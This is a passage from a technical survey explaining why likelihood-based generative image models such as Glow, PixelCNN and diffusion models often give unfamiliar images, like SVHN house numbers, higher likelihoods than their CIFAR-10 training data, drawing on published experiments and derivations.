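Moving 1% of a model's probability away from real images lowers their log-likelihood by 0.0145 bits per image. Moving half lowers it by one bit, and moving 99% lowers it by 6.64 bits. These reductions do not depend on the number of dimensions, and they are small compared with the roughly 10,600 bits needed to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph. Theis and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of 1% good image model and 99% white noise, an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Nearly all of the mixture's samples are noise, yet its log-likelihood for real images is at most 4.61 nats (6.64 bits) below that of the good model, while different models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats.

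Maximum likelihood penalises a model far more for neglecting some of the data than for generating nonsense. A model that generates nonsense half the time loses only one bit per image. Trucks make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and if a model encoded them no better than raw pixels, at 8 bits per dimension instead of about 3.46, the average code length over the whole dataset would rise by roughly 1,400 bits per image. If it gave a single truck a density of zero, the average code length would be infinite.

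Theis and colleagues show the consequence in two dimensions by fitting one round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. The maximum-likelihood fit covers all of the data and puts a lot of probability on the empty space between the clusters. Minimising either of two other measures of distance, one of which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence associated with GANs, gives a fit that covers one cluster well and misses the rest.

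In the same year, Ferenc Huszár argued in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for producing natural-looking samples, because it favours models that over-generalise. Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) use the term in the same sense in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, and also call it "zero-avoiding". They attribute the problem to the fact that training checks whether the model covers real images, but never draws images from the model to check whether they are realistic. With unlimited data and capacity, this second check would be redundant, because any probability the model places on unrealistic images lowers the likelihood of the data at least a little. Real datasets are far from this limit. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* argues that the difference between memorising and generalising disappears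 when there are about $\exp(d \log d)$ examples in $d$ dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 images is a number with more than 10,000 digits.

Lucas and colleagues write that, with finite data, the likelihood measures how much probability the model places outside the training data, "not where it goes". They say that regularisation affects that amount, while the architecture's inductive bias affects where the probability goes.

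GANs tend to make the opposite error, mode-dropping, in which the model leaves out whole kinds of data. A GAN's generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The discriminator can easily catch an implausible image, but the generator faces little penalty for never producing a truck. Lucas and colleagues compared the two errors on CIFAR-10 with the same convolutional architecture. In the table, FID is a distance between generated and real images in the feature space of a classifier, and lower is better in both columns.

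| Training | Bits per dimension on test images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| VAE (likelihood bound) | 4.4 | 171.0 |
| GAN (adversarial) | about 7.0 | 31.4 |
| Their model, likelihood only | 3.5 | 112.0 |
| Their model, likelihood and adversarial | 3.9 | 28.0 |

Lucas and colleagues could only approximate the GAN's likelihood, by adding noise and an inference network. At 7.0 bits per dimension, it is not much better than storing the raw pixels. The VAE covers the data much better but produces much worse pictures. Adding an adversarial loss to their own model reduced the FID from 112 to 28 and worsened the likelihood by 0.4 bits per dimension, so training can discourage implausible samples. This might not make the density a better detector, because a density can be badly wrong even when every sample looks fine.

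### A CIFAR-10 model with a trace of house numbers

The mixture of Theis and colleagues can be adapted to the failure that Nalisnick and colleagues measured. Let $p_C$ be their Glow model of CIFAR-10 and $p_S$ their Glow model of SVHN, and combine them:

$$q(x) = 0.99\,p_C(x) + 0.01\,p_S(x)$$

For any photograph, $q(x)$ is at least $0.99\,p_C(x)$, so a CIFAR-10 image loses at most 0.0145 bits, which is too little to detect in a test likelihood of about 10,600 bits. For a house number, $q(x)$ is at least $0.01\,p_S(x)$, so the loss relative to a model of house numbers alone is at most 6.64 bits, or 0.002 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions. House numbers therefore score about 2.06 bits per dimension under $q$, far better than the 3.464 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and a likelihood threshold would accept nearly all of them.

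One in a hundred samples from $q$ would be a house number, so someone looking through a few hundred samples would probably notice. But a weight of 1% is much larger than needed to reproduce Glow's score for SVHN. Glow scored 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 2.057 for the model trained on SVHN. The difference of 0.332 bits per dimension is about 1,020 bits per image, so a mixture could match Glow's score with an SVHN component of weight $2^{-1020}$. On average, it would generate one house number in about $10^{307}$ samples. Even a weight of $2^{-4322}$ would make house numbers as likely as photographs.

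This is an illustration of what the objective allows. Glow doesn't contain a separate model of house numbers, and nothing here explains how it arrives at its densities. The example does show that "over-generalising" covers two different faults. A model over-generalises in its samples if it often generates things that the data distribution lacks. It over-generalises in its density if such things would get about as much density as real data, or more, whether or not the model ever generates them. Three mixtures show how the faults can come apart:

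| Added to the CIFAR-10 model | Share of odd samples | Photographs, bits per dimension | Odd images, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, weight 0.99 | 99% | 3.466 | 8.000 |
| SVHN model, weight 0.01 | 1% | 3.464 | 2.059 |
| SVHN model, weight $2^{-1020}$ | practically none | 3.464 | 2.389 |

The noise mixture generates terrible samples but would detect noise well, because the 99% of its probability assigned to noise is spread over so many possible images that each one gets a tiny density. The mixture in the last row generates impeccable samples, but thresholding its density is useless for detecting house numbers.

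An adversarial loss would not help with the last row, since the discriminator scores images that the model generates, and none of these would be a house number. Inspecting samples would miss the error for the same reason. Researchers usually judge a generative model by its test likelihood and its samples, and both can be excellent while the density at house numbers is wrong by thousands of bits. Neither is therefore much evidence that the density is accurate away from the training data, as the first premise of the density argument requires.

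### New counts and combinations

Over-generalisation also shows up in samples from real models. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018), Zhao, Ren and colleagues studied it with methods from cognitive psychology. They trained GANs and VAEs on training sets in which they controlled a few simple features, then measured the same features in the generated images.

In one experiment, every training image contained the same number of coloured dots, with random colours and positions. Even with hundreds of thousands of examples, the models did not learn the number exactly. After training on images with six dots, they generated images with four to nine. In another experiment, the images were discs of which either 30% or 40% was red. The models were most likely to generate discs that were 35% red, a proportion absent from the training data. When the training proportions were 30%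 and 90%, the outputs formed a separate distribution around each.

The experiments on combinations are closer to the problem of unseen categories. One dataset contained discs that varied in size, position and redness, with about 2,000 possible combinations. Another contained images of three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. Zhao and colleagues trained models on a random selection of combinations and checked which ones the models generated. With 10 or 20 combinations in the training set, the models reproduced those almost exactly. With around 100, they also generated many new ones. The models rarely failed to generate a training combination. This is expected when the objective penalises leaving out training data, though the GANs behaved this way too.

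The pattern hardly changed between networks of 3 million and 24 million parameters, or with half or twice as many training images. According to the accompanying blog post, also titled *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, a network trained with supervision to tell seen combinations from unseen ones did so perfectly. Like the flows of Kirichenko and colleagues, the generative networks could have represented the boundary, but they did not learn it from generative training.

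These experiments measured samples, but for a VAE one can estimate what the results imply for a density detector. Zhao and colleagues counted a combination as generated if it appeared at least a tenth as often as each training combination would if samples were split evenly among them. Suppose a new combination just reaches this level and its images vary as much as those of a familiar combination. The average density of its images is lower by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. For an image the size of CIFAR-10's, that is 0.001 bits per dimension, which would be negligible next to the ordinary differences between legitimate images. So if a model generates a new category even occasionally, that category's likelihoods will probably overlap with those of the training data. Inversion requires something more, such as new images that vary less than the training images.

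### When generalising becomes excessive

The same behaviour can be the purpose of a model. In *One-Shot Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Rezende, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) wanted a model that could take one example of an unfamiliar written character and produce new variations of it, as people can. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with only 20 drawings of each character. Their model builds an image in several steps, using an attention mechanism to select which part to change.

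In the easier test, Rezende and colleagues removed three characters from every alphabet before training, so the model had seen related characters. In the harder test, they trained it on 30 alphabets and tested it on 20 others. The model produced reasonable variations in both cases, but they did not ask people to judge the results. A later review, *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), found that deep generative models still tended to produce poorly articulated strokes.

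Rezende and colleagues trained a generative model on 45 alphabets and tested it on the other five. They found only a small gap between the training and test likelihoods, and took this as a sign that the model had not overfitted. A detector meant to flag unfamiliar alphabets would need a large gap, so in the experiments on detectors the same overlap counts as a failure. The comparison isn't perfect, since this model receives an example of the new character before it generates others.

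Whether a model has over-generalised depends on which distribution the training set is meant to represent, and that can't be determined from the images alone. A new alphabet belongs to the distribution and deserves a high likelihood if the 45 alphabets are a sample of human writing in general, but not if they are a complete list of the scripts that a reading system handles. Maximum likelihood would give the same model in both cases, because the training images are the same. Likewise, a black widow is a new category for someone who identifies species of spider, but not for someone who only needs to tell spiders from beetles. In the hold-out-class tests, the answer is clear only because the experimenter removed the trucks on purpose. It is less clear whether a distribution of ordinary photographs excludes house numbers, and a later section returns to that question.

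Zhao and colleagues recognise that either outcome can be desirable. About 100 combinations are enough for someone who wants new ones, but this is a nuisance if some combinations, such as their example of a black swan, should never occur. Other researchers have been similarly ambivalent. The subtitle of *Spurious samples in deep generative models* (2018) is the question "bug or feature", and the paper gives models both an in-class and an out-of-class recognition rate. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats diffusion models as associative memories, which store patterns and retrieve them from partial cues. It examines how spurious states, stable patterns that the memory never stored, emerge as a model passes from memorising to generalising. These states are errors in a memory but may be an image generator's first original pictures.

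A user can settle the question by supplying examples of what the model should exclude. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) trained a GAN on images with six dots, using images with four, five and seven dots as negative examples. The GAN then generated only images with six dots. The negative examples showed that the number of dots matters, while their colours and positions may vary. People who use a density detector to catch unknown categories usually have no such examples.

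## Why a model can predict objects it has never seen

A model trained on photographs can give house numbers a high likelihood only if it predicts their pixel values well. It can do this because most of what makes pixels predictable has little to do with the objects shown. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and edges usually continue, whether the picture shows a house number or a horse. A model that learns these regularities from one collection can apply them to another. This explains well why the likelihoods of seen and unseen categories overlap, but it explains less well why unseen categories can receive higher likelihoods than the ones the model was trained on.

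### What a category is worth in bits

The CIFAR-10 Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues needs about 10,600 bits for a test photograph. Suppose someone could tell the model which of the ten classes the photograph belongs to. The classes are equally common, so the density of an image is the average of ten class densities:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{y=1}^{10} p(x \mid y) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{10}\,p(x \mid y)$$

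So $\log_2 p(x \mid y)$ exceeds $\log_2 p(x)$ by at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. That is about 0.03% of the total, or 0.001 bits per dimension. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to explain why a model can have an excellent likelihood and still classify poorly.

Giving a model the class label does little to improve its likelihood. In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) got 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 without labels and 2.94 with them. They attribute the slightly worse result to overfitting. The difference is 61 bits per image, eighteen times the most that a label could save. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) describes the same test with the thousand classes of ImageNet. The labels made no big difference to the likelihood, but they greatly improved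 the samples, which showed clearly distinct objects and animals.

Fetaya and colleagues also trained a version of Glow with a separate density for each CIFAR-10 class. It reached 3.47 bits per dimension but classified only 56.8% of test images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised the accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood to 3.54 bits per dimension. They also scored each test image under its most probable wrong label, and the distribution of likelihoods was almost the same as under the correct labels. A model assigns 99.999% probability to the right class out of ten when the image's log-likelihood is only about 20 bits higher under that class than under each of the others. Likelihoods vary far more than that from one photograph to the next, so a likelihood threshold can't detect that a photograph of a dog has been labelled as a truck.

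The incentive to exclude an unseen category can be smaller still. Suppose a model trains on every CIFAR-10 class except trucks but perfectly models all ten, with a tenth of its probability on trucks. Removing the trucks would lower its training loss by $\log_2(10/9)$, or about 0.15 bits per image, by the formula for spilled probability in the previous section.

However, the 3.3 bits are the value of being told the class. Capturing the shape of a truck may save far more, because a model can then predict where the wheels go without a label. An experiment by Salimans and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. They restricted PixelCNN++ to a small area around each pixel. With a rectangle of 15 by 8 pixels above the current pixel and seven pixels to its left, the best version needed 3.03 bits per dimension, and its samples lacked global structure. The unrestricted model needed 0.11 fewer bits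 per dimension, which is about 340 bits per image. This is about a hundred times the value of the label, but only a few percent of the total.

The bound also doesn't imply that a model will give trucks a high density. A model trained on the other nine classes could give every truck a density of zero without increasing its loss. Because the objective barely constrains the density of trucks, that density depends on how the model makes its predictions.

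### How a flow predicts hidden pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues worked this out for flows built from coupling layers, such as RealNVP and Glow. A mask divides the layer's input into a visible part $x_{\text{id}}$ and a masked part $x_{\text{change}}$. The layer then computes

$$y_{\text{id}} = x_{\text{id}}, \qquad y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\odot \exp\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right)$$

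where $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The effect on the likelihood comes about in four steps:

1. A network takes the visible values and outputs a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for each masked value.
2. The layer's contribution to the log-likelihood through the volume term is the sum of the scales $s$, so training favours large scales.
3. A large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift. If the remainder is big, the output lands far from the centre of the Gaussian, and the Gaussian term falls.
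4. The flow can therefore afford a large scale only where $-t$ is an accurate prediction of the masked value.

When a single layer is followed directly by the Gaussian, a masked value with prediction error $r = x_{\text{change}} + t$ contributes $s - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2e^{2s}$, plus a constant, to the log-likelihood. If the typical size of the error is $\sigma$, the scale that maximizes the log-likelihood is $s = -\ln\sigma$. Halving the error and adjusting the scale to match therefore adds one bit per masked value, whatever the picture shows.

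In the usual checkerboard mask, every masked pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two such layers on FashionMNIST, then inspected its shifts and scales on clothing images and MNIST digits. The network predicted the masked pixels accurately in both, although it had never trained on a digit. The scales were largest in the background and other patches of uniform colour, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. Early layers of a RealNVP trained on ImageNet predicted masked pixels in celebrity faces in the same way.

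To stop the model from predicting pixels from their neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP on clothing images with horizontal masks, which cover the whole top or bottom half of the picture. The first layer had to predict the bottom half from the top half, and did so poorly. But the second layer predicted the top half almost perfectly, and the third did the same for the bottom half, again for digits as well as clothing. Since a network trained on clothing could not infer the top of a handwritten digit from its bottom, the layers must have had another source of information. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half while transforming it, and the second layer used that information to predict the top half. The third layer used information that the second had stored in the same way. They call this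 coupling layer co-adaptation, and suspect that it also occurs with ordinary masks, where it is harder to see.

If these two shortcuts cause the problem, blocking them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues compared RealNVPs of identical size that differed only in their masks:

| Mask | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | unseen data higher | unseen data higher |
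| Horizontal | unseen data higher on average, by less | unseen data higher on average, by less |
| Cycle | training-type data higher on average | unseen data slightly higher |

The cycle mask divides the picture into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant. The improvement supports the proposed mechanism, but the model trained on faces still gave slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces. A narrow bottleneck inside the networks had a similar effect, which a later section covers.

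Flows can be trained to separate two of these datasets, as the previous section described, but in the same experiment they learned only how those two differ, and this did not extend to other unfamiliar images. A flow trained to accept CIFAR-10 and reject CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained to accept CIFAR-10 and reject SVHN still gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

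Another experiment shows that a flow can learn a good deal about its training category with little effect on the likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues took a RealNVP trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and computed the latent values $z$ for several images. They replaced the values corresponding to a 10-by-10 square in the centre with random ones and ran the flow backwards. A face appeared in the square, even when the rest of the picture was a house number (SVHN), and the surroundings stayed almost unchanged. The flow could evidently generate faces, yet the same kind of model gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CelebA images, with an AUROC of 0.063.

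### Models restricted to a few neighbouring pixels

If local regularities carry most of the likelihood, a model that has nothing else should do about as well on unseen data as a full model. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built one to check. Their local autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the 24 nearest pixels that come before it, three rows above and three pixels to the left. Its samples are consistent from one pixel to the next but show nothing recognisable. The table compares it with a full PixelCNN, in bits per dimension:

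| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

A raw pixel value takes 8 bits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the full model, PixelCNN, saves 4.88 bits per dimension and the local model saves 4.75, or 97% as much. The two models score equally on the house numbers in SVHN, so the local model matches PixelCNN's surprisingly high likelihood there even though it can't generate objects.

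The full model's long-range structure saves 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or 400 bits per image, and none on SVHN. When Zhang and colleagues widened the neighbourhood from two pixels to five, the score for clothing improved from 2.93 to 2.88, while the score for digits worsened from 1.48 to 1.51. They conclude that different image collections share only their local features. So the likelihood does contain a signal specific to the training data, but it is small compared with everything else in the sum. Later sections describe attempts to isolate it.

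### How little the ranking depends on the training data

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) tested how much a Glow model's likelihoods depend on its training data. They trained separate models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the varied 80 Million Tiny Images collection, then scored the same images with each. The rank correlation between the scores was above 0.96 for every pair of models, where 1 means they ranked the images identically.

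This explains the asymmetry in the earlier experiments, where a detector trained on photographs accepted house numbers and one trained on house numbers rejected photographs. If every model ranks images in the same order, house numbers get the higher likelihood both times. Adding the AUROCs for the two directions gives an estimate of how much the training set matters. If the ranking were completely fixed, they would add up to 1, while perfect detection in both directions would give 2. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' results, Glow scored 0.088 when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 0.983 the other way round, for a total of 1.07. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the total was 1.01. By this measure, training on one CIFAR collection instead of the other barely changed how the model ranked their images.

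Very simple statistics come close to this common ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far each pixel differs from the average of its immediate neighbours, made a histogram of these differences, and added up the resulting log-probabilities over the image. This score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. A small Glow trained only on 8-by-8 patches reached 0.95.

They also made hybrids of two images in Fourier space, taking the amplitudes (how strong each frequency is) from one and the phases (how the frequencies line up) from the other. A hybrid looks mostly like the picture that supplied the phases. But its likelihood depended mostly on the other picture, with a correlation above 0.8 for the source of the amplitudes and below 0.05 for the source of the phases. So the likelihood hardly depended on what a person would recognise in the hybrid.

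Glow computes its latent code in three stages, from fine to coarse, and the log-likelihood is the sum of their contributions. The first two stages dominate this sum. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the last-stage values of a CIFAR-10 image with the earlier-stage values of a house-number image, the object in the resulting image came entirely from the last stage. This was also the stage whose contribution depended on the training data, with an average correlation between models of only 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. When a CIFAR-10 model used this contribution alone as its score, it detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.929. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 0.600, so even the part of the likelihood that reflects whole objects hardly separates new objects from familiar ones when both come from the same source.

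The architecture also matters. A Glow with fully connected layers in place of convolutions had an AUROC of 0.81 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, while the ordinary version had 0.15. It was a much worse density model, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9. Without convolutions, the model presumably had more difficulty learning the local regularities that help predict both clothing and digits.

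### Denoisers that adapt to the input

Diffusion models have no masks and no fixed pixel order, but they have the similar task of estimating a clean image from a noisy one. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) show in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* that the denoiser's excess error, weighted and added up over all noise levels, sets an upper bound on the divergence between the true density and the model's.

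"Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations" compares pairs of convolutional denoisers trained on non-overlapping sets of celebrity faces. Each pair generated images from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each model reproduced its own training faces. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that were in neither training set. Since the result barely depended on which faces each model had seen, something in the network and its training must have determined how it generalized from them.

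To find out what, Kadkhodaie and colleagues analysed how the denoiser responds to small changes in its input $y$. Its output can be written as

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k \cdot y)\,e_k$$

The denoiser breaks the noisy image down into patterns $e_k$, keeps those with $\lambda_k$ near 1, and suppresses those with $\lambda_k$ near 0. Both the patterns and $\lambda_k$ depend on the image. The patterns turned out to be ripples that run along the contours of whatever is in the picture and across its smooth regions. The procedure does not require the contours to belong to a face.

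Two further experiments indicate that the network brings this tendency to any data. One used pictures of discs that vary in only five ways (two for position, and one each for size, disc brightness and background brightness). At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and suppress the rest. The trained denoiser also kept some ripples along the edge of the disc and in the background. No disc in the data varies in these ways, so this looks like a small-scale case of over-generalisation. In the other experiment, the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. The scrambled collection holds the same information, but the network denoised it substantially worse.

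Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, go further and predict individual outputs. Since the unrestricted optimum only copies training images, they asked what the best possible denoiser would be if it had to obey two restrictions that convolutions impose. Under locality, the estimate for a pixel depends only on a small patch around it. Under equivariance, the same rule applies everywhere in the image. The solution is a weighted average over all patches $\varphi$ from all training images:

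$$\hat{x}(\text{pixel}) = \sum_{\varphi} w_\varphi\,\varphi(0), \qquad w_\varphi \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|\text{noisy patch} - a\varphi\|^2}{2(1-a^2)}\right)$$

Here $\varphi(0)$ is the central pixel of the training patch, and $a$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. Each part of the picture moves towards the training patch it most resembles. Distant parts can move towards patches from different images, so the result is a mosaic. In the paper's simplest example, the training set is one all-black picture and one all-white picture. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the procedure can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it, such as stripes two pixels wide.

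This formula requires no training apart from setting the patch size at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli compared its outputs with those of trained convolutional networks that started from the same noise. For the best-matching architecture, the median $r^2$ (the share of variation that the formula explains) was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets. The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs, which arise because the patches in the last steps are too small to show how many legs are already there. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77, and the network's images often contained more coherent objects than the formula's mosaics. Large modern generators use attention, so the theory describes them less completely.

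The architecture may also not be the root cause of this locality. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it comes from the statistics of the images. If so, replacing convolutions might not remove it, because a more flexible network would learn to rely on nearby pixels anyway.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) cites the papers by Kadkhodaie and colleagues and by Kamb and Ganguli to explain why a denoiser trained on one dataset can restore images from another. Neither cited paper tested unseen categories, but *DUO* shows a model trained on celebrity faces producing plausible reconstructions of noisy house numbers.

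### When unseen data score higher

Shared local structure explains why a model predicts unseen images about as well as its training data. It does not by itself explain why the model would predict them *better*, since the model was fitted to the training data, which have the same local structure.

Javid and colleagues prove a result about the ideal denoiser that separates the two issues. The difference in average denoising error between unseen and training-type data is

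$$\Delta = \left(E_{\text{unseen}} - E_{\text{train}}\right) + M, \qquad M \geq 0$$

Each $E$ is the error of a denoiser made specifically for that kind of data, and $M$ is the extra error from using a denoiser made for the other kind. Shared structure keeps $M$ small. The unseen data have lower total error than the training data only if their $E$ is smaller by more than $M$.

Glow's likelihoods split in the same way. House numbers take only 0.332 more bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model than under the SVHN model, and shared structure can explain why this difference is so small. But house numbers under the SVHN model also take 1.407 fewer bits per dimension than photographs under the CIFAR-10 model, and this much larger difference produces the inversion. The coupling-layer account partly explains the larger difference, because large uniform patches allow large scales.

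Coupling layers can't fully explain the inversion, since models without them show it too. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN. This contradicts Just and Ghosal, whose Gaussian separated the same two datasets perfectly. The discrepancy may come from how each group prepared the images, since even a little added noise would mask the low-variation directions that probably produced Just and Ghosal's result. The result of Wang and colleagues still shows that an inversion requires neither a deep network nor a coupling layer.

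Inversion doesn't require a second dataset either. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes, pixel by pixel, and their flow model gave the blends higher likelihoods than the real ones. Averaging two pictures lowers their contrast and softens their detail, which makes each pixel easier to predict from its neighbours, even when the result is something unfamiliar, such as a half-and-half mixture of a dog and a truck.

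## Why simple data can outscore the training data

Even a model that matches the training distribution exactly can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones if the unfamiliar inputs are simpler, so better training would not prevent this inversion. In that case, premises 2 and 3 of the density argument both fail because the unseen inputs have a high true density and the legitimate ones a lower one.

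### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in an input is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model is exactly this distribution. Its log-density, in nats, is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. In a sample, the squared values average about 1, so $\|x\|^2$ is close to 3,072 and the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the centre. Yet samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. This is because the volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{3071}$, which grows faster than the density falls until $r$ reaches about 55.

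Unseen data with the same mean but half the standard deviation have a squared length of about 768, so they outscore genuine samples by $(3072-768)/2 = 1{,}152$ nats. Genuine log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the AUROC is practically zero. The probability that the model would generate a point as close to the centre as a typical unseen one is below $10^{-424}$.

The detector works perfectly when the model is trained on the narrow data and tested on the wide data. The model then scores the wide data 4,608 nats below its own samples. Photographs and house numbers show the same asymmetry.

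Small differences add up across dimensions. If the unseen data have a standard deviation of 0.95 instead of 1, the AUROC is about 0.44 in ten dimensions but 0.002 in 3,072. This fits Kim and colleagues' conclusion that inversions are rare in tables partly because tables have fewer dimensions than images.

The shell at radius 55 is this Gaussian's typical set, the region that holds nearly all of the probability. For other distributions, the typical set is usually defined as the points whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density. The centre of the Gaussian is outside the typical set because the density there is too *high*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that images of house numbers likewise fall in a dense region outside an image model's typical set, though the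 next section describes objections.

Image models have something like the Gaussian's centre. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduced a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards high densities. It produced cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level, even when the training data contained no such images. These pictures had significantly higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, and the usual samplers do not produce them.

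### House numbers and the variance of pixels

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for trained models by approximating the log-likelihood with a quadratic around a point $x_0$:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top H\,(x-x_0)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Averaging this expression over the unseen distribution $q$ and over the training distribution $p^*$ gives the gap between their expected log-likelihoods. If both distributions have their mean at $x_0$, the gradient term averages to zero, leaving

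$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left[H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right]$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the two covariance matrices. Around a peak the curvature is negative, so data that vary less get a higher likelihood. In the Gaussian example $H$ is minus the identity matrix, and the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3072 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1{,}152$ nats, as before.

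They applied the formula to the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input. The curvature then reduces to one number per colour channel, $-\alpha_c^2/\sigma^2$, where $\alpha_c$ depends only on the network's weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian. The data enter only through the variance of each channel, added up over all 1,024 pixels, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

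| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| Second | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| Third | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 |

The predicted advantage of house numbers is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. For a constant-volume flow trained on CIFAR-10, their estimate of SVHN's average log-likelihood minus CIFAR-10's cannot be negative, whatever the model's weights. That would explain why neither an ensemble nor early stopping made a difference. Under a model trained on ImageNet, SVHN has the highest likelihoods, followed by the CIFAR collections and then ImageNet, which is the reverse of their order by variance.

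They also tested the idea by greying images, moving all pixel values towards the middle value of 128. This shrank the variance and raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

The derivation involves several simplifications. Nalisnick and colleagues call the quadratic a crude approximation, and it is accurate only near $x_0$. The means of the two collections differ by up to 38 pixel values out of 255. The calculation treats pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and ignores that a coupling layer computes its shifts from other pixels. It also covers only the constant-volume flow, while ordinary Glow and PixelCNN show the same inversion.

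Treating pixels as uncorrelated matters most, and two later experiments show why. In one, Kim and Yoon removed the inversion by adding faint noise to the SVHN images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.1 to each SVHN variance in the table, so they all remain far below the CIFAR-10 variances. If total variance determined the order, SVHN would still have received the higher likelihood.

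The other experiment used images that were each a single random colour. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that CIFAR-10 models gave these images the highest likelihoods of all twelve collections they tested. The simplified formula instead predicts a low likelihood, because each channel has a summed variance of about 85 over a collection of these images, well above CIFAR-10's.

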